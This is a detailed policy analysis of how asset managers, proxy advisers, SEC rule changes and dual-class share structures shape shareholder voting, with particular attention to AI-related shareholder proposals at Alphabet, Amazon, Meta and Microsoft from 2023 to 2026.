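Republican officials have accused large managers of using other people's savings for political ends. Eleven state attorneys general sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that the managers had used their shareholdings and their membership of climate initiatives to suppress coal production. Westcott reports that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement supporting the case in May 2025. Managers who supported slowing the AI race across the industry could face a similar claim, since they own shares in most of the competitors.

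The SEC also changed the rules that affect how investors talk to companies. An investor with more than 5% of a company's shares has to disclose its holding, but can use a short form if it doesn't seek to influence control. In February 2025 SEC staff narrowed the conditions for using the short form. A manager that tells a company it won't support the directors unless the company changes its policy might now have to file the long form, which is a serious burden for a firm that owns more than 5% of hundreds of companies. Large managers responded by being less forceful in meetings with companies and publishing fewer explanations of their votes during the voting season.

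Political pressure could explain the fall in support in 2025, when many managers also removed references to diversity and ESG from their voting guidelines. But about 70% of the decline since 2021 had already happened by 2023, before these federal measures. State officials and members of Congress were criticising ESG investing by then, and Alliance suspected that this made managers more cautious. Nobody has measured how much it affected their votes. A manager has little reason to admit that it changed a vote out of fear, and could easily say that the proposal was too prescriptive, whether or not that was the reason.

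A change in investors' preferences is the least convincing of these explanations, and the other three probably reinforced one another. A vote against an AI proposal could likewise result from its wording, general wariness of social proposals or fear of a lawsuit.

### Vanguard's 241 votes

Vanguard's stewardship team evaluated 241 environmental and social shareholder proposals at US companies in 2025 and supported none, according to Morrison's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report*. The total almost certainly includes conservative proposals, since it is slightly higher than Alliance's count of all environmental and social votes in the first half of that year. Vanguard also backed 99.6% of management's proposals at large and medium-sized US companies in the year to June 2025.

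Among Vanguard clients who picked a voting policy in 2025, investors with 18% of the participating money chose the ESG policy. A fund that split its votes in the same proportions would have cast up to 18% of them for each proposal that policy supported. Under its own policy, Vanguard cast none for those proposals, because it makes one decision for all the shares the policy covers, however large the minority that disagrees.

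Vanguard can fairly reply that most of this money went to policies that would usually have opposed the same proposals. A majority vote of its participating clients, weighted by money, would have rejected nearly all of them. The exception is the ESG fund, where most of the investors who made a choice picked the ESG policy, but the shares of those who made no choice still followed the fund's own policy.

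Splitting the votes would change few outcomes. If clients of all three large managers had the same preferences as Vanguard's participants, splitting would add at most about five points (18% of just over a quarter) to support among independent shareholders. An E&S proposal with 15% support would still fail easily, but its supporters could show the company that 20% of its investors wanted the change, which the board might find harder to ignore.

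Vanguard defends its record on financial grounds. People with very different politics own the same index fund, and the manager can safely assume only that they want their savings to grow. A manager who voted on any other basis would be spending some clients' money on other clients' causes. Vanguard said in 2024 that its lack of support for these proposals did not reflect a change in how it applied its policies. In each case, it had found either that the proposal did not address "financially material risks to shareholders at the companies in question" or that it was too prescriptive. BlackRock called many proposals redundant because the companies already managed the risks they raised.

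This is a strong argument for a single policy when the manager can't find out what its clients want. It is weaker now that millions of clients can tell the manager what they want, and Vanguard partly accepts this by offering them a choice. The argument also depends on how the manager defines financial value. Vanguard's test covers only the company that receives the proposal, so it leaves out any gain that an AI delay would bring to the fund's other holdings.

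An asset manager that supports no proposals also gives companies very little information through its votes. A company can't tell whether Vanguard thought a proposal was almost good enough or absurd unless Vanguard's stewardship team explains in private.

### The advice behind the votes

US companies hold about 250,000 votes a year on directors and policies, and most funds can't afford to study them, so they buy research and recommendations from proxy advisers. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, had 91% of the mutual fund business in 2021, according to *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice* (Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, 2024). US regulators also encouraged funds to vote, and funds took this to mean that following an independent adviser would protect them from accusations of bias.

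Câmara and colleagues modelled how a profit-seeking adviser chooses its advice. Each fund gives some weight to a proposal's social return and the rest to its financial return. Some funds also care more than others about voting correctly. A pension fund cares a lot if unions and newspapers study its votes, while an index fund cares little if its customers never look at them. The adviser can charge more to funds that care more, so its advice matches the funds' average preference, weighted by how much each one cares.

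Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine funds give social returns a weight of 0.1 and score 0.1 for how much they care about their votes, while a tenth fund scores 0.9 on both. The average weight on social returns, counting each fund in proportion to how much it cares, is 0.5, so the adviser recommends a proposal with a social gain of 2 and a financial loss of 1. If all ten funds follow the advice, the proposal passes unanimously. If the nine funds had the facts, they would vote against it, because it is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 to each of them.

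More competition might not solve this. Rival advisers would offer different kinds of advice to different customers, and the typical fund might end up with advice that suited it less well. Forcing uninformed funds to vote can make things worse, because funds that would have abstained follow the advice instead.

The model fits 2021, when ISS backed 72% of conventional environmental and social proposals, better than 2025, when it backed 13%. The preferences of ISS's customers may have shifted, but ISS was also facing hostile lawmakers, and the model does not include political risk.

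In 2026, environmental proposals that ISS supported averaged 33% of the vote, against 14% for those it opposed. For social proposals the figures were 34% and 10%. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports these figures but warns that they show only a correlation. Investors may be following ISS's advice, or they and ISS may simply like the same proposals.

The sudden change at ISS in 2025 gives a better idea of its influence. The share of conventional E&S proposals it backed fell by 42 points in a year. If a favourable recommendation added about 20 points of support, as the 2026 gap might suggest, this change alone should have cut average support by about eight points. Average support fell by only five, and some of that fall must have had other causes. The influence of ISS therefore seems real but much smaller than the raw gap suggests, unless the 2025 proposals were better than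 those of 2024, which would have hidden part of the effect. In 2024, ISS's backing rose from 50% to 55% while investors' support fell.

The old system of standard voting advice is already breaking up. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a presidential order of December 2025 accused proxy advisers of promoting political agendas, and that in January 2026 a senior SEC official questioned whether a manager who routinely follows standard recommendations meets its duty to clients. J.P. Morgan and Wells Fargo have reduced their reliance on the advisers. A 2025 Texas law requires advisers to disclose more when their advice departs from a board's recommendation or rests on non-financial factors. ISS and Glass Lewis won a court order against the law, but the order did not cover smaller firms. The non-profit As You Sow, which publishes a voting policy for socially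 minded investors, responded to the law by temporarily siding with management on every item at Texas companies.

Glass Lewis has gone furthest. In May 2025 it said it would help clients write their own voting guidelines, and that October it announced that from 2027 it would no longer issue a single set of standard recommendations. Clients will instead choose among several perspectives or use their own policy. This should make it easier to see whose views a vote expresses. But every fund will also need its own position on AI, and a fund that can't afford to develop one may vote with the board.

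### Codes of stewardship

UK regulators have tried to improve how managers use their influence by setting a standard, the UK Stewardship Code. It is a voluntary set of principles for institutions that invest other people's money. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditing and company reporting, first issued it in 2010 and has rewritten it three times.

Under the 2012 version of the Code, stewardship meant promoting the long-term success of companies so that the people who ultimately provided the capital also prospered. The Code had seven principles, and a manager signed it by publishing a statement on how it followed each one, or why it did not. Many of the statements were similar, and in 2016 the FRC began to grade them. John Kingman's independent review of the FRC concluded in 2018 that the Code was not effective in practice, because it dealt mainly with policies and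 little with results.

The 2020 version set a higher standard. Managers and pension funds had to report every year on what they had done under twelve principles and on the results, and the FRC assessed each report before accepting the applicant. In the first round it accepted 125 of 189 applicants. The code also broadened the definition of stewardship to managing capital to create long-term value for clients, "leading to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society".

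The 2026 version dropped that last phrase from the definition, which now refers to "long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries". Managers may still pursue social goals if their clients want them to. Reporting has become lighter, with a description of policies every four years and a shorter report on activities and outcomes every year. The change in definition matters considerably for a question such as whether an AI company should delay a release. Under the 2020 wording, harm to the public was a stewardship concern, whereas a manager working from the 2026 wording could treat it as relevant only if it affected clients.

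There is little good evidence that signing changes what managers do. BlackRock and Legal & General were both on the FRC's first list of signatories to the 2020 Code, yet they belong to the two groups of managers whose votes on E&S proposals moved far apart. The Code does not tell managers how to vote, so neither firm necessarily broke it, but a signature is a poor guide to how a manager will vote.

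Rajna Gibson Brandon and colleagues studied a similar pledge, the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment, by comparing the portfolios of institutions that had signed it with those that had not. Signatories outside the US held companies with better ESG ratings, but US signatories' holdings were rated no better than other investors', and some were rated worse. Signing may not have caused the better ratings outside the US, since institutions that already invested this way had the most reason to join.

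### What large investors ask of companies on AI

Some asset managers have published what they expect from companies that develop or use AI. In 2023, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, said that boards should take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI, and that companies should be open about how their systems work and include human oversight in their risk management. Legal & General, one of the largest British managers, groups its expectations under governance, risk management and transparency.

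Requests like these suit an investor with thousands of holdings, because a bank and an AI developer can both meet them, but they are too general to settle a safety tradeoff. A company could have a responsible board committee, a published policy and a risk process, and still release a model that many of its shareholders would rather it withheld.

Hedge funds ask for much more specific things. Westcott describes campaigns in 2026 in which Starboard Value urged the travel site TripAdvisor, and Irenic Capital Management urged the social media company Snap, to adopt AI faster to cut costs. TripAdvisor reached a settlement that gave Starboard four seats on a ten-member board. Snap announced in April that it would lay off 16% of its staff and increase its use of AI. Neither company develops the most advanced models, and these campaigns were about using AI rather than building it. Still, they show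 what a determined investor can get when directors have to choose between a deal and a public fight. No large index manager has put comparable pressure on companies to be cautious about AI.

### What happens after a vote succeeds

Boards are free to ignore even a large vote in favour of a request, but ExxonMobil acted on one. In 2016 about 38% of votes supported a proposal that the company report on how policies to limit global warming to 2°C would affect its business. In 2017 the proposal won about 62%, against the board's advice. Exxon agreed to publish the analysis, and in early 2018 it reported that its existing reserves faced little risk.

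The vote therefore changed what Exxon disclosed, which was all the proposal covered, but did not directly change what it produced. That vote was advisory, whereas the 2021 election of three directors nominated by Engine No. 1 was binding.

Many companies act before a vote. Trillium Asset Management and New York State's pension fund both withdrew proposals at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club in 2026, probably after reaching agreements with the company. Counting only votes therefore misses some of the proposals' influence. But a concession does not prove that many investors wanted it. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group, won settlements from AT&T, Chevron, PepsiCo and two drug companies over the costs of their climate and diversity programmes. Most of the companies agreed to say that they base their sustainability investments on rigorous financial analysis.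 Similar proposals that went to a vote averaged about 1% support.

Companies can also stop disclosing information. AT&T and Fastenal, an industrial supplier, stopped publishing data on the race and sex of their workforces about two years ago. In 2026 New York City's pension funds asked them to start again. The request won 28.7% of the vote at AT&T and 23% at Fastenal, although Fastenal's board did not oppose it.

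## Shareholder proposals on AI, 2023 to 2026

AI became a regular subject of shareholder proposals in 2024. Like climate and diversity proposals, they reach the ballot under Rule 14a-8, through the company's proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. Several of the 2024 proposals went to media companies, including Netflix and Paramount, probably because AI had been a central issue in the 2023 Hollywood strikes. But Alphabet, Amazon and Meta account for the great majority of votes on AI, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Apple, IBM, Shopify and Tesla have also received AI proposals.

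### Who can file, and what a company can refuse to print

The SEC's rule *Shareholder proposals* requires a filer to have held at least $2,000 of the company's voting stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Shareholders cannot pool their holdings to reach these amounts. A filer may submit one proposal per meeting, of no more than 500 words including the supporting argument, and must offer to discuss it with the company.

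Pension funds can easily meet these conditions, but new investors cannot. Someone who bought shares in Anthropic's offering of November 2026 cannot file before November 2027, or before November 2029 if they hold less than $15,000 of stock. Holders of Alphabet's non-voting shares, which make up 45% of the company's stock, cannot file at all. Savers in an index fund cannot file either, because the fund is the shareholder.

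The timetable is also slow. A proposal must arrive at least 120 days before the anniversary of the company's last proxy statement. Alphabet filed its 2026 statement on 24 April and held its annual meeting on 5 June, so proposals for the next meeting are due around 25 December 2026, and shareholders would probably vote on them in June 2027. A request to delay a particular AI model by six weeks would be out of date long before the vote, so an AI safety proposal has to concern a standing policy, such as what evidence a company requires before it releases any model.

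A company may leave a proposal out on any of 13 grounds, and has to show that the ground applies. Three of them could block a proposal about AI safety:

- **Ordinary business.** A company can exclude a proposal about its ordinary business operations, and deciding when to launch a product is plainly part of running a business. Dow Chemical used this argument, among others, against the request to stop making napalm. The SEC's staff sided with Dow, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they never explained which argument had persuaded them.
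- **Substantial implementation.** A company that already publishes a safety policy could argue that it has done what the filer wants.
- **Director elections.** A proposal may not question the competence or judgement of someone standing for the board, which rules out a complaint that a particular director has neglected safety.

A company can also exclude a repeat proposal if shareholders have voted on much the same subject in the past five years and the latest vote, held within the past three, fell short of a minimum level of support. The minimum is 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three or more. It used to be 3%, 6% and 10%, according to Proxy Preview's *Contesting Proposals at the SEC*.

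### The SEC's staff stop refereeing

For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal would ask the SEC's staff for a "no-action letter" saying that the staff would not recommend enforcement against the company for doing so. The letters were not binding, but they strongly influenced which proposals reached a vote.

On 17 November 2025 the SEC staff stopped giving their views for the season that ran to September 2026, except on the argument that a proposal is improper under state law. Paul Atkins, the agency's chairman, had said a month earlier that he had "high confidence" the staff would accept this argument against non-binding proposals at companies registered in Delaware if a lawyer's opinion supported it. The argument could have removed most of those proposals from the ballot, but no company asked for the staff's view on it. The staff also offered to reply that they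 did not object to excluding a proposal if the company stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for doing so. They would rely on that statement alone.

The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026), issued on 14 August, ended both arrangements. Companies must still notify the SEC and the filer when they exclude a proposal, but the staff will no longer reply. A filer who thinks the company is breaking the rule has to go to court.

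Companies did not exclude every proposal they disliked after SEC staff stopped answering their exclusion notices. They sent the SEC over 100 fewer notices in the 2025–26 season, while shareholders filed about 20% fewer proposals, according to Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*. Atkins said in July 2026 that "the world did not end" after the change, according to *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process* (Brady, Breheny and colleagues, 2026). Companies may have feared lawsuits. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* describes a significant increase in cases that filers brought in federal court.

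Altiorem found that exclusions fell disproportionately on new and revised proposals, which the totals don't show. This matters for AI because a proposal about catastrophic risk or the release of AI models would be new. Amazon's record shows the difference that staff review can make. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals, the staff agreed in five cases, and four of the others reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

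### What the filers asked for

The table sorts the main AI proposals by subject, with the filers' names in brackets. Microsoft published its figures after its meeting of 5 December 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, provides the Alphabet figures for 2026, and Glass Lewis provides those for Amazon and Meta. The Alphabet result for 2025 is calculated from a copy of the company's filing on Equibles.

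| Subject | Company and year | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Microsoft 2025 | Report on oversight of the data its AI uses | 13.4% |
| | Alphabet 2026 | Report on risks from improper use of outside data (National Legal and Policy Center) | 12.2% |
| | Meta 2026 | The same | 10.2% |
| Misinformation | Alphabet 2026 | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation (Vancity Investment Management) | 9.3% |
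| Energy and climate | Amazon 2026 | Report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | 18.4% |
| | Microsoft 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% |
| | Alphabet 2026 | Report on climate goals, given data-centre power use (Trillium) | 7.3% |
| | Meta 2026 | Similar to the request at Amazon | 6.9% |
| Water | Alphabet 2026 | Report on water use in AI development (Inspire Investing) | 1.5% |
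| Board oversight | Alphabet 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI (a Canadian church pension plan) | 3.7% |
| Workers | Amazon 2026 | Create an AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% |
| Censorship and bias | Microsoft 2025 | Report on censorship by generative AI | 0.7% |
| | Alphabet 2025 | Report on discrimination by generative AI | 0.5% |
| Misuse by customers | Microsoft 2025 | Report on how well its human-rights checks work | 26.3% |

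Glass Lewis's figure for the workers' council is so far below the next lowest that it may be an error.

None of these proposals addresses catastrophic risk, the decision to release a model, or the loss of human control over AI. The same is true of the rest of Alphabet's 2026 ballot and Microsoft's 2025 ballot, and of every other AI proposal that Glass Lewis describes. The request about Alphabet's audit committee comes closest, because a committee responsible for AI could choose to examine release decisions. Investors at these meetings have therefore never voted on a safety tradeoff. Nearly all the requests are for reports, which cost a company little and would not slow it down.

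One likely reason is the ordinary business exclusion. Another is that the companies receiving the most proposals sell advertising, cloud services and consumer products, so filers have focused on the harms of those businesses. Anthropic, whose main business is developing AI models, has had public shareholders only since November 2026.

The best-supported request in the table is also the one most concerned with serious harm to outsiders. It followed criticism and protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology, GeekWire reported. Microsoft's shareholders will vote on 8 December 2026 on a new version, which asks the company to assess whether customers such as armed forces are using its AI and cloud services to commit human-rights abuses. The 56 filers, led by a Catholic religious order, together own more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, compared with $80 million for the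 previous year's 60 filers, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The same document quotes a co-filer as saying that 56% of non-insider investors at Palantir, a data-analysis company, voted for a human-rights assessment.

These results suggest that investors respond more to documented misuse than to general worries about AI. That could work against proposals about catastrophic risk, which need investors' support before a catastrophe happens.

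### Why the average fell

By Glass Lewis's count, average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Taken alone, these figures make it look as if investors' interest in AI risk collapsed.

But support for resubmitted proposals hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The training-data request went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta, and the emissions request went from 20.1% to 18.4% at Amazon. (Glass Lewis's percentages for Alphabet differ by about a tenth of a point from those in the table.) The number of AI proposals at the three companies reached double digits for the first time, and the new ones included the water request, which won 1.5%. Most of that year's fall in average support therefore probably came from the change in which proposals were put to a vote.

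The larger drop between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain. It coincided with the general fall in support for environmental and social proposals described in the previous section. Average support for those proposals, excluding conservative ones, fell by about five points, while support for AI proposals fell by more than eleven. New filers with less popular requests, such as the one about discrimination by generative AI at Alphabet, account for some of the difference. Investors may also have become less willing to second-guess AI companies whose shares were rising, but the averages cannot show whether they did, because the proposals changed from year to year.

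### Alphabet's ballot without the founder class

At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' votes lower the published support for shareholder proposals. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten, and its Class C shares none. Class B makes up 6.9% of shares but carries 58.9% of the votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B shares and control 52.7% of all votes, so no proposal can pass if both oppose it.

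Alphabet does not publish results by class, but its filings make it possible to estimate how shareholders outside Class B voted. The 835.8 million Class B shares carry 8.36 billion votes. On the training-data proposal, shareholders cast 1.51 billion votes in favour and 10.81 billion against, and 0.05 billion abstained. If every Class B vote went against the proposal, the other shareholders cast 2.45 billion votes against it, and about 38% of their 4.01 billion votes, including abstentions, were in favour.

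The table applies the same calculation to other proposals on the ballot. The last column removes only the Class B votes held by directors and executives, who own 92.2% of that class, and treats all other holders as outsiders.

| Alphabet proposal, June 2026 | Published support | Without any Class B votes | Without directors' and executives' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% | 82% |
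| Training data | 12.2% | 37.6% | 32% |
| AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% | 25% |
| Climate goals and data centres | 7.3% | 22.6% | 19% |
| AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% | 10% |
| Water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% | 4% |

The third column assumes that Class B shareholders cast all their votes and always sided with the board. This is a reasonable guess for the founders, but nobody outside the company can check it. The last column shows that the estimates do not depend heavily on the remaining 7.8% of the class.

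The recount also leaves out investors who did not vote. Other shareholders cast only about 4.0 billion of the 5.8 billion Class A votes, so the 1.51 billion votes for the training-data proposal were 26% of the Class A total. None of the columns include holders of the non-voting shares.

The same calculation can be done roughly for Meta, where the founder's side holds 60.8% of the votes. The published result for the training-data proposal was 10.2% in favour. If the founder's side cast all its votes against, at least 26% of the other votes cast were in favour.

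Microsoft has no founder class, so its votes can be used to check the recount. A proposal with the same title as Alphabet's won 13.4% there, far below the 38% that the recount gives for Alphabet's other shareholders. The gap could mean that Alphabet's outside investors worry more about data, or that the recount overstates their support. They may also be voting in protest, since the founders decide every result and an outside investor can back a proposal they find only half convincing without any risk that it will pass. The results are closer for the request about data centres and emissions, which won 18.4% at Amazon and an estimated 23% among Alphabet's other shareholders.

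Founder votes also affect which proposals shareholders can resubmit. Alphabet's shareholders have voted on the training-data proposal twice, and the latest result was below the 15% minimum that applies after two votes, so the company could exclude it in 2027. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the proposal can return, but only because the paper wrongly applies that minimum after three votes. Meta could exclude its version for the same reason as Alphabet. If the SEC counted only votes from outside the founder class, both proposals would clear even the 25% minimum.

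### What a low vote can hide

Even the corrected figures are a poor measure of how much investors worry about AI, because a proposal often combines several questions and the vote total doesn't show investors' reasons for voting as they did. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* gives the text of the training-data proposal, which asks for an annual report on the risks to the company's "operations and finances, and to public welfare" from unethical or improper use of outside data. An investor might support it out of fear of copyright lawsuits, concern for privacy or a wish to protect the public. Another might share all these concerns and still vote no because "unethical" is too vague or a yearly report seems excessive.

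Some investors who vote against a proposal may agree with the filer about the danger but trust the board to handle it. Alphabet's board recommended voting against all ten shareholder proposals in 2026. On training data, misinformation, climate and water, it said existing policies already covered the subject. It answered the audit committee proposal by pointing to the Risk and Compliance Committee it had set up in October 2025. A voter could reasonably conclude that the work was under way, though the committee met only once in 2025. Glass Lewis also suggests that investors may think audit committees already have too much to do.

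Institutions also hold most of the outside votes. Vanguard rejected every environmental and social proposal it evaluated in 2025, so its votes against AI proposals would be the same whether or not its clients were worried about AI.

The filer's politics may also affect the vote, though less than campaigners on either side tend to claim. Conservative groups filed four of the ten proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot. Two, on viewpoint diversity and "politicized" content moderation, won about 0.2% each. The training-data proposal, from another conservative group, won more support than any other except the one on equal voting. Large investors evidently give less weight to who filed a proposal when its subject seems relevant to the business.

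### The case for taking the votes at face value

Sceptics can answer that the filers asked for very little and most investors still did not support them. A company can write a report on training data without giving up revenue or delaying a product, so voting for one would be the easiest way for investors to show serious concern about AI. Even without the Class B votes, every AI proposal at Alphabet fell well short of half. Amazon and Microsoft have no founder share class, and none of the proposals in the table reached 30% at either company. A National Legal and Policy Center proposal asking Microsoft to report on how it sources its AI data did better in December 2024, with about 36%, but it also failed.

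Alphabet's outside shareholders were willing to vote against the board on other issues. By the same recount, about 96% of them opposed it on equal voting, and only about 41% supported its executive pay. Only 11.5% opposed it on AI oversight, which weakens the argument that low votes merely reflect trust in the board.

Proposals on equal voting and pay affect shareholders' own power and money, and large managers have settled views on them that they apply at every company. Few managers have views on AI detailed enough to decide whether an audit committee or another committee should oversee it. Glass Lewis concludes that investors will not override a board unless the filer identifies a clear problem and proposes a sensible solution. That standard is much easier to meet for an unequal share structure, which anyone can see, than for a risk on which experts disagree.

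The sceptics still have the stronger argument about institutions, because the votes are good evidence that large asset managers do not see AI disclosure at these companies as a pressing problem. The votes are weak evidence of what savers think, and weaker still as evidence of support for a costly delay, since an investor can support a report and oppose a delay, or think reports useless and favour a firm rule on releases.

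### The proposal to abolish the rule

The SEC (2026) proposed on 16 September to rescind Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own documents. It argues that Congress never gave it the power to decide which subjects belong on the ballot, and that filers use the rule to influence companies in ways its drafters did not intend. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, denies that the aim is to silence shareholders. He argues that the federal rule has kept states from developing their own rules, and that states now competing to attract companies would have good reason to write sensible ones.

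The SEC reasoned differently in 1942, when it adopted the rule's predecessor. Shareholders could already raise proposals in person at a meeting under state law, so a company that knew about a proposal and left it out of its materials would mislead everyone who voted by proxy. In 1947 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's authority to issue the rule in a case against the Transamerica Corporation. The company's bylaws had in effect let managers decide which proposals went to a vote. A ruling that old from a single appeals court may not persuade judges today, but the case shows what companies might put in their own governing documents if the federal rule disappeared.

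The two sides also disagree about costs. According to the shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, the SEC estimates that rescinding the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on the rule's benefits. At that rate, Alphabet's ten proposals cost it about half a million dollars, compared with a profit of $132.2 billion in 2025. McRitchie cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe in which a company's shares gained 1.3% more than expected after a governance proposal passed. But that research concerns changes to shareholders' rights, so it does not show that reports on AI pay for themselves.

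Groups that agree on little else defend the rule. Ceres, a non-profit that promotes sustainability, has asked the SEC to withdraw the plan. The National Legal and Policy Center, which filed the training-data proposal at Alphabet, has been asking companies to keep shareholders' proposal rights whatever the SEC does. *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to do so through 2027. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) reports that the Center has made the same request to Procter & Gamble and Oracle. ESG Dive reported that a July 2026 petition from investors suggested a compromise in which the SEC would keep the rule and give up only the no-action letters.

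Shareholders could still raise proposals at a meeting without the rule, if state law and the company's bylaws allowed it. But outsiders would learn much less from the result, because the SEC also wants to change how companies use the proxies they collect. At present, a company generally cannot cast other people's votes on an outside proposal if it received the proposal in time and the filer canvasses enough shareholders directly. Under the plan, the company could cast the votes of everyone who returned its voting card, even on a proposal the card did not mention, unless the shareholder had ticked a box to forbid it.

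Suppose a shareholder asks an AI company to publish its conditions for releasing a model, and the company leaves the proposal off its proxy card. Holders of 90% of the votes return the card, and holders of a tenth of those votes tick the box that stops the company from voting their shares on the proposal. The company could then cast 81% of the votes against it, whatever those shareholders think about AI. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) lists two alternatives that would make the result more informative. One would reverse the default, so that the company could vote only the shares of holders who tick the box. The other would give each proposal its own box.

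A separate SEC proposal would end the filing of notices of exempt solicitation, which investors use to argue publicly for a shareholder proposal without collecting proxies themselves. The letter about Microsoft's human-rights checks was one such notice.

Comments on the rescission closed on 20 November 2026. McRitchie expects the SEC could hold its final vote before the 2027 annual meeting season, and is urging Congress to demand hearings first and to consider writing a right to file proposals into federal law. If the SEC rescinds the rule by then, it will be gone before people who bought Anthropic's shares in November have held them long enough to use it.

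## Dual-class shares, foundations and mission companies outside AI

Shareholder proposals and voting choice let investors express their preferences, while other arrangements stop investors from overriding the wishes of a founder, a family or a charity. Companies that sell newspapers, insulin, yoghurt and ice cream have tried several of these arrangements, some for decades.

### How a tenth of the shares can carry half the votes

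Most dual-class companies give each insider share ten votes and each public share one, according to Renaissance Capital, which researches share offerings. A founder who holds all the ten-vote shares then controls a majority of votes with just over 9.1% of the company's shares. With 20 votes per insider share, 4.8% is enough. The rocket company SpaceX, which raised more than $85 billion in June 2026, uses the ten-to-one ratio. Elon Musk has a claim to about 42% of its profits and controls more than 80% of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a research survey by Adams and Ferreira (2026).

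Since 1994 US stock exchanges have let companies list with unequal votes but have not let listed companies reduce the votes of existing shareholders, so buyers know what voting rights they are getting. Evidence from Belgium suggests that this matters. In the 1930s the Belgian stock exchange put one asterisk beside companies that had always had unequal votes and two beside those that had adopted them later. Parliament abolished the structure in 1934. Investors in the late adopters reacted very badly to the asterisks and welcomed the abolition. Those in the early adopters ignored the asterisks and slightly disliked the abolition. Adams and Ferreira warn that share price reactions to a law affecting every company at once are hard to interpret.

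In 2025, 37 of 90 US listings (41%) had unequal votes, up from 16 of 72 the year before (Ritter 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*). Adams and Ferreira get about 35% because they leave out a common tax-driven structure. Founders account for most of the long-term rise. One study in Adams and Ferreira's survey found that founder-controlled dual-class companies grew from 3% of listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019, and that founders kept more control when private capital was plentiful. A founder who can raise money privately has less need to accept public investors' terms.

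Extra votes let a shareholder pursue an aim through the company while other owners bear much of the cost. If a decision costs a company $100 million, a founder with 9.1% of the shares loses $9.1 million and the other owners lose the rest. This makes it easier for the founder to delay a dangerous product, but also to pursue a vanity project. The New York Times Company uses dual-class shares to protect its newspaper's independence. The Ochs-Sulzberger family trust, which has this as its stated aim, holds nearly all the shares of the class that elects about 70% of the directors. Holders of the public shares elect the others.

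Unequal votes also block the "amoral drift" that Hart and Zingales describe, in which a bidder who cares only about money buys a careful company and makes it careless. In a study of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies, buyers acquired 16% of the companies, compared with 32% of similar companies with a single share class. But boards replaced chief executives at about the same rate in both groups, roughly 7% of companies a year. Dual-class shares seem to protect companies from takeovers more than they protect managers from dismissal, though the sample is small.

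### What outside investors gain or lose

Ritter compares the returns on US listings from 1980 to 2024 with the market's return over the three years after the first day of trading. The figures are averages, in percentage points.

| Listings | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | +13.8 | −15.4 |
| Other companies | −17.1 | −25.8 |
| All | −6.7 | −22.0 |

The apparent advantage to investors of dual-class technology companies over single-class ones may partly reflect when the companies listed. In Ritter's yearly counts, 48% of the dual-class technology listings date from 2015 or later, compared with 7% of the single-class ones. About a fifth of the single-class technology companies listed in 1999 or 2000, around the peak of the dot-com boom. When Ritter compares each company with others of similar size and valuation, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 29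 points to 21.

*The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026), by the index provider MSCI, found the opposite. It examined 60 US companies that each raised at least $1 billion when they listed between 2011 and 2021. The median company with unequal votes trailed the US market by 22.4 percentage points a year up to the end of 2025, and the median single-class company trailed it by 16. Among companies with full price data, 19 of 24 with unequal votes fell by more than 70% from their peak, compared with 11 of 22 single-class companies. A median doesn't reflect how much the best companies gained, whereas Ritter's averages include a few enormous successes. With such a small and recent sample, neither result settles the question for a company that lists today.

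Returns after a listing may also not reflect the cost of unequal votes. If buyers expect to lose by having little say, they pay less for the shares, and the insiders who sell at the listing bear the loss. A study of 1990s listings found this pattern in dual-class companies, whose shares sold at lower prices relative to earnings and earned normal returns afterwards.

*The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) compared 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones as they aged. It measured value by Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. At the end of the year of listing, the average q was 3.20 for dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others. The advantage lasted about six years, and from the seventh year the q of dual-class companies was about 0.2 lower than that of single-class ones. The early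 premium appeared only at companies run by relatively young founders, and the later discount was concentrated at companies where insiders had sold shares while keeping their votes.

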